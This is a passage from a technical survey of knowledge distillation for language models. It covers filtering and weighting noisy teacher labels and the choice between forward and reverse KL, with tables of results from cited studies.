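A student can also help find errors in individual labels, because it tends to learn the correct ones sooner. Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, observed this in grammatical parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. Partway through training, some of the student's parses were better than the teacher's parses it was learning from.

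Correct labels follow regular patterns, and each example of a pattern reinforces the others. An odd mistake has little in common with the rest of the data, so the student takes longer to fit it. Zhao's method, Peer-Advised KD, uses the delay:

1. Train a student on all the teacher's labels.
2. Compare its predictions with those labels and keep the examples on which they agree best.
3. Train a second student, the peer, on these examples alone.
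4. Have the peer relabel the remaining examples.
5. Train the final student on both sets.

The teacher was a 175-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and had access to 50 human-labelled sentences. The student had 220 million parameters. The scores are F1, which here measures the overlap between predicted and correct parses.

| Model | News text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
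| Teacher | 74.5 | 62.3 |
| Student, all teacher labels | 77.2 | 65.6 |
| Student, best-fitted labels only | 78.1 | 68.2 |
| Student, with the rest relabelled by the peer | 78.6 | 69.0 |

Even without filtering, the student outperformed its teacher. Most of the further gain came from dropping the labels the student had fitted poorly, and relabelling them added less than a point. But the method probably shares the weakness of voting. A mistake that the teacher makes every time is a regular pattern, so the student will learn it as readily as a correct one.

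### Known answers, tests and checkers

When the correct answer is known, a developer can discard every trace that fails to reach it, as DeepSeek did for R1's reasoning problems. This checks only the answer, so a trace with faulty reasoning may pass by luck, especially on a multiple-choice question. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) tested whether this matters by having people read the rationales for a set of date puzzles and remove any with faulty or misleading steps. Student models trained on the hand-checked set did 5 to 11% worse than those trained on every rationale with a correct answer. The stricter filter left them with fewer examples.

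Guha and colleagues found that even the basic check may not be worth its cost. Their main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's traces and averaged its scores on eight mathematics, programming and science tests. To compare filters fairly, they generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. These are the results for mathematics questions:

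| Answers used | All eight tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random selection | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| No answers containing other languages | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Answers that a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 | 61.4 |

No filter beat a random selection, including one that kept only answers matching the majority, so the comparison directly tests voting as a filter. In programming and science, some filters did better than a random selection, but none clearly beat training on all the answers.

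Automatic tests of computer programs gave a similar result. A GPT model wrote tests for Python answers, and the researchers trained one student on 16,000 examples filtered by those tests and another on 16,000 examples chosen at random. The student trained on the random examples scored higher on all three programming benchmarks, with 38.5 against 36.0 on LiveCodeBench. A flawed test can reject a correct program, so this result is weak evidence about filtering with reliable tests.

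Larger students may benefit more from answer checking. On an earlier version of the dataset, checking the answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. The reversal has no established explanation. The smaller student may still learn how to set up a problem and check a step from a long trace with a wrong final answer, whereas a wrong label in a classification task provides no other useful information.

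Other choices made more difference than filtering:

- **The teacher.** Replacing R1 with QwQ-32B raised the average by 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with mathematics questions, although R1's own average across the benchmarks was slightly higher.
- **The questions.** Selecting questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long answers, improved results by 4 to 6% over a random selection.
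- **Repeated answers.** With the size of the training set fixed, 16 answers to each of a few questions worked about as well as one answer to each of many. On science questions, the averages were 36.2 and 35.0.

The last result suggests that a developer would do better to train on all 16 answers than to reduce them to one label by voting. Guha and colleagues did this in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples, without filtering any answers. Their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 55.3 over 12 tests, while DeepSeek's student of that size, trained on filtered traces, averaged 42.9. The two students also differed in their teachers, questions and amounts of data, so filtering explains at most a small part of the gap.

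### The questions a filter removes

Filtering for correct answers discards hard questions more often than easy ones. When Guha and colleagues had a model grade mathematics questions by difficulty, R1 solved more than 75% of the easiest and fewer than 57% of the hardest. Such a filter would therefore remove less than 25% of the easiest questions and more than 43% of the hardest, though hard questions had improved the student most.

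Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMAAA*, also found that difficult examples are valuable. They trained small models to find names in text and to identify relations between people, using 500 labels from ChatGPT. The average F1 was 79.2 when they chose the examples on which the small model was least confident, and 75.3 when they chose examples at random. A filter based on the small model's own confidence would remove many of these difficult examples first.

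How many questions are lost depends on the filter. The next table shows the chance that a question stays in the training set, again assuming independent attempts and two-way labels.

| Teacher is right on this question | One attempt, must match known answer | Five attempts, at least one must match | Five attempts, must be unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 95% | almost 100% | 77% |
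| 50% of the time | 50% | 97% | 6% |
| 10% of the time | 10% | 41% | 59%, nearly all with the wrong label |

Requiring all of the teacher's answers to a question to agree removes the questions on which its answers vary, but keeps most of those on which it is confidently wrong. When the correct answers are known, repeated attempts can be checked against them, which recovers many hard questions that a single attempt would lose. Extra calls are therefore most useful on problems the teacher has just failed, provided that the answers are hard to guess. With binary labels, an attempt can match the correct answer by luck, and its reasoning trace may be worthless.

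Without known answers, a developer can give doubtful examples a lower weight instead of dropping them. Having a person check about a hundred of the unanimous labels is also worthwhile, because further voting will not remove the errors among them. If those errors are common, the remedy is a better teacher or human labels for that kind of question.

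## Weighting examples by how far their labels can be trusted

Giving doubtful teacher labels less weight in the loss has improved accuracy by less than a point in most tests, with larger gains when the teacher is poor. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Similar methods applied to individual tokens save memory more reliably than they improve the student. Dropping an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so *DataFlex* (2026) describes selection as a special case of weighting.

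### A weight that cancels the teacher's errors

Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, assume that every input has one true label. The teacher gives a wrong label with probability p and the true label otherwise. Write ℓ_true for the student's loss against the true label and ℓ_wrong for its loss against the wrong one. The average loss on the teacher's labels is then

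(1 − p) ℓ_true + p ℓ_wrong = ℓ_true × [ 1 + p (d − 1) ]

where d, the distortion, is ℓ_wrong / ℓ_true. Clean labels would give ℓ_true alone, so the weight has to cancel the square bracket:

w = 1 / [ 1 + p (d − 1) ]

Multiplying the average loss by w gives ℓ_true for every input, so the weighted loss over the whole dataset equals the clean loss in expectation.

For example, suppose a teacher labels positive film reviews correctly 80% of the time, and the student gives one such review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The student's loss is 0.357 if the teacher's label is "positive" and 1.204 if it is "negative", so the average loss is 0.8 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.204, or 0.526. The distortion is 1.204 / 0.357, or 3.38, and the weight is 1 / (1 + 0.2 × (3.38 − 1)), or 0.68. Multiplying the average loss by this weight gives 0.357, the same as the loss on the correct label.

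| Student's probability for the true label | Average loss on the teacher's labels | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.526 | 0.68 | 0.357 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.223 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.19 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Without weights, the loss is lowest when the student gives the true label a probability of 0.80, which reproduces the teacher's error rate. The weighted loss keeps falling as that probability rises.

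In practice the true label is unknown, so the developer has to estimate both p and d:

1. Train the teacher and the student on the available labelled data.
2. Run both on a small set of clean examples that the teacher has not seen. Record each model's margin, which is the gap between its two highest probabilities, along with the teacher's errors and the distortion.
3. For each example the teacher has labelled, find the clean examples with the most similar pair of margins. Average their error rates and distortions.
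4. Put these averages into the formula, and cap the weight at 1.

The cap matters when the student and teacher make the same mistake. The distortion is then below 1 and the formula gives a weight above 1, which would push the student further towards the wrong label.

Iliopoulos and colleagues compute the weights once before the main training, or once per pass through the data, and otherwise keep them fixed. A fixed weight reduces the effect of an input's right and wrong labels equally. If the review in the example were the only training data, the student would still settle at 0.80. Fixed weights can help only because examples share patterns, which lets reliable labels outweigh doubtful ones on similar inputs.

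Across five image datasets, weights computed once raised the student's accuracy by 0.07 to 0.84 points. Updating the weights after every pass usually helped more.

### Mixing the error into the student's prediction

Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *SLaM*, leave the weight alone and change the student's prediction before computing the loss. For two labels, the formula is

mixed prediction = α f + (1 − α)(1 − f)

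where f is the student's probability for a label and α is the chance that the teacher is right. With α at 0.8, a student that gives "positive" 0.70 has a mixed prediction of 0.62. A student that is certain of "positive" has a mixed prediction of 0.80, exactly the rate at which the teacher gives that label. The loss therefore falls from 0.576 at f = 0.70 to its minimum of 0.500 at f = 1. After training, the developer removes the mixing and uses f.

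With more than two labels, SLaM assumes that the true label is among the teacher's top k. It also assumes that a teacher's mistake is equally likely to be any of the other labels on that list.

SLaM estimates α with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the teacher's margin increases. Kontonis and colleagues usually fit it to 500 clean examples. They attribute SLaM's advantage over weighting to this simpler model of the teacher's errors. Weighting's use of fixed weights may be another reason, since SLaM, unlike a fixed weight, changes the probability at which the student settles even for a single input.

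The table gives accuracies from their comparison, in percent. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of images with 10 and 1,000 classes.

| Test | Clean labels used to train the teacher | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Weighting | SLaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17,500 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet | 64,000 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
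| ImageNet | 384,000 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| Film reviews | 500 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 87.7 |

SLaM helps a great deal when the teacher is weak but hardly at all when the teacher is good. If the teacher never makes mistakes, α is 1 and SLaM is the same as ordinary distillation.

The film reviews are the only language test in either study. The teacher and student in that test were two sizes of ALBERT, a small text classifier. SLaM gained about one point with the weakest teacher and 0.2 points with the strongest, which is less than the variation between runs. Even the one-point gain may be too high, because Kontonis and colleagues kept each method's best test score from any training pass and tried five settings of SLaM.

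### A test with labels from large language models

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) provides a test closer to current practice. Two large language models labelled the names in four collections of text, and small models such as DistilBERT learned from the labels. The large models missed some names, marked some words that were not names, and gave some names the wrong type or boundaries.

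One method gives each token a weight of 1 or 0 during training. A token gets a weight of 0, which removes it from the loss, only if the student's prediction disagrees with the teacher's label and the student's confidence is below a threshold. The method sets this threshold from the training data, without clean labels.

The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | No weighting | One threshold for all tokens | Threshold for possible missed names | Threshold for tokens labelled as names |
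|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (biomedical) | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes (mixed sources) | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The best version for each dataset gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points, but no version helped on all four datasets. The right version depends on which error the teacher makes most often, and a developer needs some clean labels to find that out. Four existing loss functions designed for unreliable labels gained at most 0.9 points on any dataset, and usually almost nothing.

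Removing all the wrong labels and no correct ones would help far more. When Merdjanovska and colleagues did this on NoiseBench, using the correct labels to find the errors, the student scored almost as well as one trained on clean data. The weakness is therefore in identifying the errors.

### Which tokens should count most

When the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, each token can have its own weight. Most methods for choosing these weights estimate how much the student can learn from a token, not whether the teacher is right about it. They use the teacher's uncertainty, the student's uncertainty, or the disagreement between teacher and student, and they usually measure uncertainty by entropy.

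Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues (2026) compared these criteria under the same conditions in *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one on 80 million tokens of web text. For each criterion, they trained the smaller model on the 20% of positions that the criterion ranked highest. The scores are averages over three runs. Accuracy covers five tests, and perplexity is measured on one of them, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

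| Positions used | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 61.9 | 12.2 |
| All | 64.4 | 7.3 |
| Random 20% | 64.2 | 7.7 |
| Highest teacher entropy | 63.2 | 9.4 |
| Highest student entropy | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Largest reverse KL | 64.7 | 6.8 |
| Student entropy plus forward KL | 65.1 | 6.8 |

Training on a random fifth of the positions worked almost as well as training on all of them, which leaves little room for improvement through better selection. Selecting positions by teacher entropy did worse than selecting them at random, perhaps because a teacher is most uncertain where many continuations are acceptable and the student has little to correct.

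The small advantage of selecting positions disappeared when Tavor and colleagues trained on GSM8K solutions. Training on all positions gave 71.6% accuracy on that test, compared with 70.2% for a random fifth of positions and 69.5% for the fifth with the highest student entropy.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, combined student uncertainty with disagreement for on-policy distillation. They point out that entropy alone cannot distinguish a student that is confident and right from one that is confident and wrong. Their method works as follows:

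1. The student writes a solution, and both models compute their probabilities at every position.
2. The method measures the student's entropy and the reverse KL at each position, then rescales both to run from 0 to 1. Call them h and δ.
3. Each position gets the score h + δ − hδ, which is high if either number is high.
4. The student trains with reverse KL on the highest-scoring half or fifth of positions and ignores the rest.

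A token with h = 0.05 and δ = 0.70, where the student is confident but the teacher disagrees, scores 0.72. A token with h = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, where both agree, scores 0.07, although entropy alone would rank the two equally.

These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher:

| Tokens used | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
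| 50%, by student entropy | 78.6 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| 50%, largest disagreement | 76.3 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| 50%, highest combined score | 79.1 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
| 50%, lowest combined score | 72.3 | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| 20%, by student entropy | 74.1 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 20%, highest combined score | 77.6 | 24.5 | 23.2 |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring halves shows that the score is informative. Its advantage over entropy is less certain, because the two methods also selected tokens differently. The entropy method drew tokens at random, favoring uncertain ones, while the combined method always took the highest-scoring ones. Tavor and colleagues had found that taking the top of an entropy ranking beat random draws by 1.8 points, so the selection rule could account for much of the difference. Each AIME test also has only 30 problems, which adds to the uncertainty. The memory saving is clearer.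 Training on half the tokens, chosen by entropy, cut peak memory from 72 to 38 gigabytes.

Song and Zheng point out that disagreement between teacher and student does not directly test whether a token is correct. One of Xu and colleagues' own examples shows this. A student adding 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 had written "19" and gave "0" a probability of 91%. The teacher preferred "6", so the token scored highly as a confident error. But the sum is 200, so no digit after "19" could have made the answer correct, and the teacher's choice would have produced 196.

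Two other studies concern tokens on which the teacher and student disagree strongly. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training works as long as the student moves towards the teacher on a small group of these tokens. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) instead selects positions where the teacher favours tokens already among the student's top candidates. Training on only the 5% of tokens selected this way often beat training on all of them.

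The benefit of weighting may depend on the setting. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found no consistent gain from selecting tokens by entropy or by the teacher's preference when a model learns from a copy of itself. More elaborate weights can also slow training. Song and Zheng describe MetaOPD, which estimates how an update at each token would affect the student's predictions on reference solutions and nearly doubled training time in one test.

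### How weighting fails

Weighting examples by the teacher's confidence requires more confident labels to be right more often, but the confidence does not have to equal the accuracy. If a teacher assigns 99% confidence to labels that are right 80% of the time, the clean examples show the true rate.

Suppose SLaM assumes the teacher is right 80% of the time at a given confidence level, but on one kind of two-way question the teacher is right only 40% of the time at that same level. Ordinary training would lead the student to give the wrong label a probability of 0.60. SLaM raises this to 0.67, because it treats some of the correct labels as the teacher's errors.

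With a black-box teacher, vote shares can stand in for probabilities, but they are also high when the teacher repeats a mistake. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) notes that asking the model how confident it is can be unreliable too.

A small clean set makes the weights unreliable. With 2,000 clean examples, Iliopoulos and colleagues base each weight on about 22 neighbours. If the true error rate is 20%, an estimate from 22 examples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Iliopoulos and colleagues name inaccurate estimates as the main limitation of their method.

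Those clean labels might also be more useful as training data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with 7,500 labelled images, using another 2,000 to set the weights raised accuracy from 68.3% to 69.0%. Ordinary distillation with 10,000 labelled images reached 72.5%, because both the teacher and the student had more labelled training data. A developer who cannot retrain the teacher can still train the student on the clean labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite evidence that training on a small clean set is better than using it to choose between models.

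Weights can also reduce the influence of rare but correct answers, since both models tend to be less confident about them. Suppose a class makes up 100 of 10,000 examples and has an average weight of 0.3, while the rest average 0.9. Its share of the total weight falls from 1% to about 0.3%, even if all its labels are correct.

Something similar probably happened with the single threshold for names. Most tokens are not part of a name, and students' confidence differs between name tokens and other tokens. Merdjanovska and colleagues think the shared threshold removed many correct labels while keeping wrong ones, which would explain the loss of 5.2 points on BC5CDR. Using both separate thresholds together also failed, because it removed more than twice as many tokens as either alone.

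A developer can guard against this by adding up the weights for each class and rescaling any class that has lost much of its share. As a related precaution, *RED-CT* (2024), a method for training small classifiers on language-model labels, sends the least confident labels within each class to human experts.

### When to weight and when to drop

Whether to drop doubtful labels or give them less weight depends partly on how much information they still carry. With two equally common classes, a label that is certainly right carries 1 bit, one that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits, and one that is right 55% of the time carries 0.007. Dropping 10,000 labels that are 80% reliable discards as much information as 2,800 perfect labels, while dropping 10,000 that are 55% reliable discards only as much as about 70.

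Weighting is preferable when doubtful labels are still right much more often than chance and the student needs those examples, such as those that cover hard questions or rare classes. It also requires a confidence measure that usually ranks correct labels above wrong ones, and at least a few hundred clean examples to check it. SLaM is the better first choice for a classifier with a weak teacher. If the teacher is already about as accurate as the student could become, ordinary distillation is simpler and performs about as well.

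Dropping an example makes more sense than weighting it when its label is close to a guess or its answer is unusable as a whole, such as a trace that ends in repetition. It also saves the computation of training on that example. Song and Zheng describe FiRe-OPD, which combines the two approaches by first discarding whole responses and then weighting the tokens in those that remain.

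## Matching the teacher's probabilities

A developer who has the teacher's probabilities must still choose how to measure the student's mismatch with them. Forward KL has worked better than reverse KL in pretraining. In later training, the choice between them has often changed scores by less than a point, but it strongly affects how varied the student's answers are.

### Two imperfect students

Suppose the prefix is "She poured a cup of" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. Two small students each fail to copy the teacher:

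| | tea | ink | coffee | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Student A writes "tea" and "coffee" equally often, as the teacher does, but writes "ink" about a third of the time. Student B avoids "ink" but almost never writes "coffee", which the teacher writes half the time.

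Forward KL multiplies each log-ratio by the teacher's probability. B's low probability for "coffee" adds 0.49 × log(0.49 / 0.02), or 1.57, while A's high probability for "ink" adds little because the teacher's probability for it is only 0.02. Reverse KL multiplies by the student's probability, so A's "ink" adds 0.32 × log(0.32 / 0.02), or 0.89, and B's "coffee" adds little. Forward KL is therefore lower for A, and reverse KL is lower for B.

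B writes better than A. Over ten positions like this one, B has an 82% chance of never producing "ink", the same as the teacher, while A has only a 2% chance. But B is a poor choice for anyone who wants several different answers. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes more generally that reverse KL can stay low while the student matches the teacher's other tokens badly.

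The direction of the divergence matters only when the student is some way from matching the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the two directions produce almost the same updates when the match is nearly perfect.

### MiniLLM and the case for reverse KL

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argued that small language models are usually in student A's position. A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a prompt can have far more good responses than a small model can represent. Forward KL makes the student try to cover them all, so it also gives too much probability to text the teacher would almost never write. They therefore minimised reverse KL over whole responses:

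loss = average of log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response, and p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The average is over the student's responses, so MiniLLM also changes the source of the training text. Using the teacher's responses instead would require weighting each one by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Distillation Traps and Guards* and got estimates ranging from almost zero to about 100 billion.

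In MiniLLM, each token's reward is the sum of log(q / p) over that token and all later ones. This caused three problems, and Gu and colleagues had a remedy for each:

- The rewards were noisy. They calculated each token's immediate effect exactly, over the whole vocabulary, and used sampling only for its effect on later tokens.
- Small students learned to repeat phrases that the teacher scored highly. They drew the training responses from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities.
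- Short responses earned more, so a student could learn to write nothing. They divided the reward from later tokens by the number of those tokens.

The test used 500 held-out prompts from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers. GPT-4 scored each response, and the table gives the total as a percentage of the score for the human answers.

| Student and teacher | Human answers only | Forward KL on human answers | Teacher's text only | MiniLLM | Teacher |
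|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 760 million from 1.5 billion | 50.7 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion from 13 billion | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion from 13 billion | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion from 13 billion | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

MiniLLM beat forward KL by 1.3 to 8 points. But the comparison changes both the divergence and the training text, and later experiments suggest that the divergence accounts for little of the gain. *ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained students on the same human-written answers with each divergence and measured how much the students' outputs overlapped with reference answers. A GPT-2 student scored 18.1 with forward KL and 18.4 with reverse KL, and a TinyLLaMA student scored 24.0 and 24.1.

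In pretraining, reverse KL did much worse than forward KL. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The students' loss on real text was 2.75 with forward KL, 2.78 with both divergences together and 3.37 with reverse KL. Ordinary training, without a teacher, gave 2.81. The measure favours forward KL, since the loss is very high wherever the student gives almost no probability to the actual next token. Even so, the student trained with reverse KL did worse than the one with no teacher. Reverse KL can also do worse when a student has to learn new facts. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one model learning new facts reached 11% accuracy with reverse KL and 38% with forward KL.

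### The effect on variety

Zucchet and Linderman proved that forward KL leaves an imperfect student more uncertain than its teacher. Once training has converged, multiplying all the student's logits by a number slightly above or below 1 cannot reduce the loss. Averaged over the training prefixes, this requires

Σ p(a) z(a) = Σ q(a) z(a)

where z(a) is the student's logit for token a. For any one prefix, log p(a) is z(a) minus a constant, so the equation still holds with log p(a) in place of z(a). Reversing the signs gives

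H(p) = −Σ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + forward KL

again on average. Whatever mismatch remains becomes extra entropy in the student. The three-token example shows the same tendency, though neither student is the product of training. The teacher's entropy is 0.78, A's is 1.10 and B's is 0.20.

The first equality applies to ordinary training too, because next-token loss is forward KL with the text as the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman found that the OLMo 2 models' entropy closely matched their loss on the data they were last trained on. When such models are wrong, they tend to spread probability over unsuitable tokens rather than put too much on one.

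No similar guarantee exists for reverse KL. It usually lowers the student's entropy, but in a small simulation it raised entropy once the student had too much to learn. Zucchet and Linderman did not see that reversal in the average entropy of real language models when they distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. The source of the text had only a third to a half as much effect as the choice of KL.

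Low entropy is most dangerous in self-distillation because each new teacher is a copy of the student, so any loss of variety carries over. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on chemistry questions with reverse KL, its entropy collapsed.

### Mixing the two directions

The two divergences correct different mistakes, which is clearest from how they change the student's logits. The gradients, which training moves against, are

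forward KL: p(a) − q(a)

reverse KL: p(a) × [ log( p(a) / q(a) ) − reverse KL ]

For student B, forward KL pushes "coffee" up with a strength of 0.47 and reverse KL with only 0.08. Reverse KL multiplies its correction by the student's own probability for the token, so it does little to raise a token whose probability is already near zero. For student A, reverse KL pushes "ink" down with a strength of 0.68 and forward KL with 0.30.

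ToDi combines the two separately for each token in the vocabulary. The forward term gets a weight of

w(a) = q(a) / ( q(a) + p(a) )

and the reverse term gets the rest. B's "coffee" has w = 0.96, so its loss is almost entirely forward KL, while A's "ink" has w = 0.06. Jung and colleagues treat w as fixed when they compute each update. The method raised the GPT-2 student to 18.7 and the TinyLLaMA student to 24.8, which is 0.5 and 0.8 points above forward KL. Swapping the weights made the GPT-2 student worse than giving both terms equal weight, so the gain does seem to depend on matching the divergence to the mistake. It is still small, and overlap with a reference answer is a crude measure of quality.

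Skewed divergences instead limit how large the ratios can get. *DistiLLM* (2024) mixes some of each model's probabilities into the other's:

skewed forward KL = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / [ α q(a) + (1 − α) p(a) ] )

skewed reverse KL = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / [ (1 − α) q(a) + α p(a) ] )

With α = 0.1, no ratio can exceed 10, even if one model gives a token almost no probability. This makes training steadier, but it can also change which student has the lower loss. Skewed forward KL is 0.26 for A and 0.67 for B, and skewed reverse KL is 0.37 for A and 0.50 for B, so A now has the lower loss in both directions.

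*DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the two forms to different text. It uses skewed forward KL on the teacher's responses to raise the student's probability of good text. On the student's own responses, to which the teacher often assigns low probability, it uses skewed reverse KL to lower the probability of bad text. The earlier DistiLLM work found no benefit from blending the two on one kind of response, but splitting them by source made training faster and improved the results. The mixing also limits how far the probability of the student's own text falls. A simpler method that only widened the gap between the two kinds of response lowered that probability so much that the student lost abilities from pretraining and began to write degenerate sentences.

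Skewing by itself may not help. In Jung and colleagues' comparison on fixed text, neither skewed form beat plain reverse KL for either student.

*KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) recommends a target made of 75% teacher and 25% student probabilities for continued pretraining, though its printed formula reverses these proportions. With this method, a 1.4-billion-parameter student averaged 43.6 on nine tests, compared with 42.3 with forward KL and 42.4 before distillation. The method also matched the teacher's internal activity, so the mixture may explain only part of the gain.

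### Forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, choose which divergence to use at each position in the text. They first measured how reverse KL affects a student's reasoning. On AIME problems, an 8-billion-parameter teacher had an entropy of at least 1.0 at 18.5% of its tokens, while its 1.7-billion-parameter student did at only 6.8%. These uncertain positions are often where a solution could go several ways.

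Their method keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69, so two good options are not enough to add the forward KL term. The teacher in the tea-and-coffee example has an entropy of 0.78, which is also just below the threshold.

They also tuned a forward-KL baseline by varying the share of training text that the student wrote. The best setting used only the student's text, as did the other methods in the table. The scores are averages over MATH-500, the AMC 2023 competition and two years of AIME. Pass@8 is the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct.

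| Loss | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, tuned | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Reverse KL | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at a random 20% of positions | 29.4 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL everywhere | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 31.7 | 50.7 |

The entropy-aware loss beat tuned forward KL by nearly two points in accuracy and more than three in pass@8. Reverse KL alone was barely better than forward KL, which again suggests that most of MiniLLM's gain came from its training text. Adding forward KL at every position did as well on pass@8 as adding it selectively, so choosing the positions mainly helped accuracy.

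The reverse KL in these runs scored only the token the student had written, while the added forward KL used the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information. The entropy-aware loss improved on reverse KL most for a 4-billion-parameter student, whose pass@8 rose by 5.1 points over six tests and whose average accuracy rose by 1.8.

A developer whose product generates one answer per question could therefore start with either divergence. If the product samples several answers and picks the best, or if reinforcement learning will follow distillation, the loss should include forward KL, because both methods depend on the student producing different attempts.

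### Storing part of the distribution

Keeping only the teacher's highest probabilities saves storage but biases the student. In the soup example, the top two tokens are "hot" at 0.70 and "salty" at 0.25, which add up to 0.95. Forward KL on those two alone is lowest when the student gives them 0.74 and 0.26, leaving nothing for "thin". The student becomes too confident and learns nothing about the rest of the vocabulary.

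Random sampling avoids this bias. The software repeatedly draws tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and stores each token's share of the draws. With 20 draws, "hot" gets 14 on average, "salty" 5 and "thin" 1. Any single set of draws is inaccurate, but the shares average to exactly the teacher's distribution, so the average correction to the student is also right.

Anshumann and colleagues compared these options with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 300-million-parameter student:

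| Stored at each position | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 2.81 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 |
| Top 50, with all other tokens pooled into one | 2.77 |
| Top 50, with the leftover probability given to the true next token | 2.76 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 |

Training on only the teacher's top 12 tokens gave worse results than training without a teacher, while training on about 12 tokens sampled from the teacher's distribution matched training on the full distribution. Training with sampling was about 10% slower than ordinary training for this student and about 2% slower for a 3-billion-parameter one, not counting the teacher's single pass over the text. Sampling also came close to the full distribution in a larger run with a 3-billion-parameter student and 100 billion tokens, where the loss was 2.35 with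 sampling, 2.34 with the full distribution and 2.50 with the top 12.

Sampled targets suit forward KL but not reverse KL. Most tokens in a sampled target have a probability of zero, and reverse KL is infinite if the student gives any of them a positive probability. Sampling the targets before training also requires fixed text, so it doesn't work with text the student writes as it learns.

With reverse KL or mixed losses, developers usually compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for a short list of top tokens during training. Zucchet and Linderman found that variety then depends on how the loss handles the remaining tokens. When the list comes from the student, pooling the remaining tokens into one extra token raises the student's entropy as the list gets shorter, while rescaling the listed probabilities to add up to 1 keeps the entropy about the same.

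### Noise in the tail

Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary also has a drawback. Zhan and colleagues measured how much each token contributed to the divergence between teacher and student in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Common tokens such as "a", "the" and the comma contributed far more than their share, but only when the calculation included tokens that were very unlikely in context. They suspect that models give common tokens a little probability whatever the text is about.

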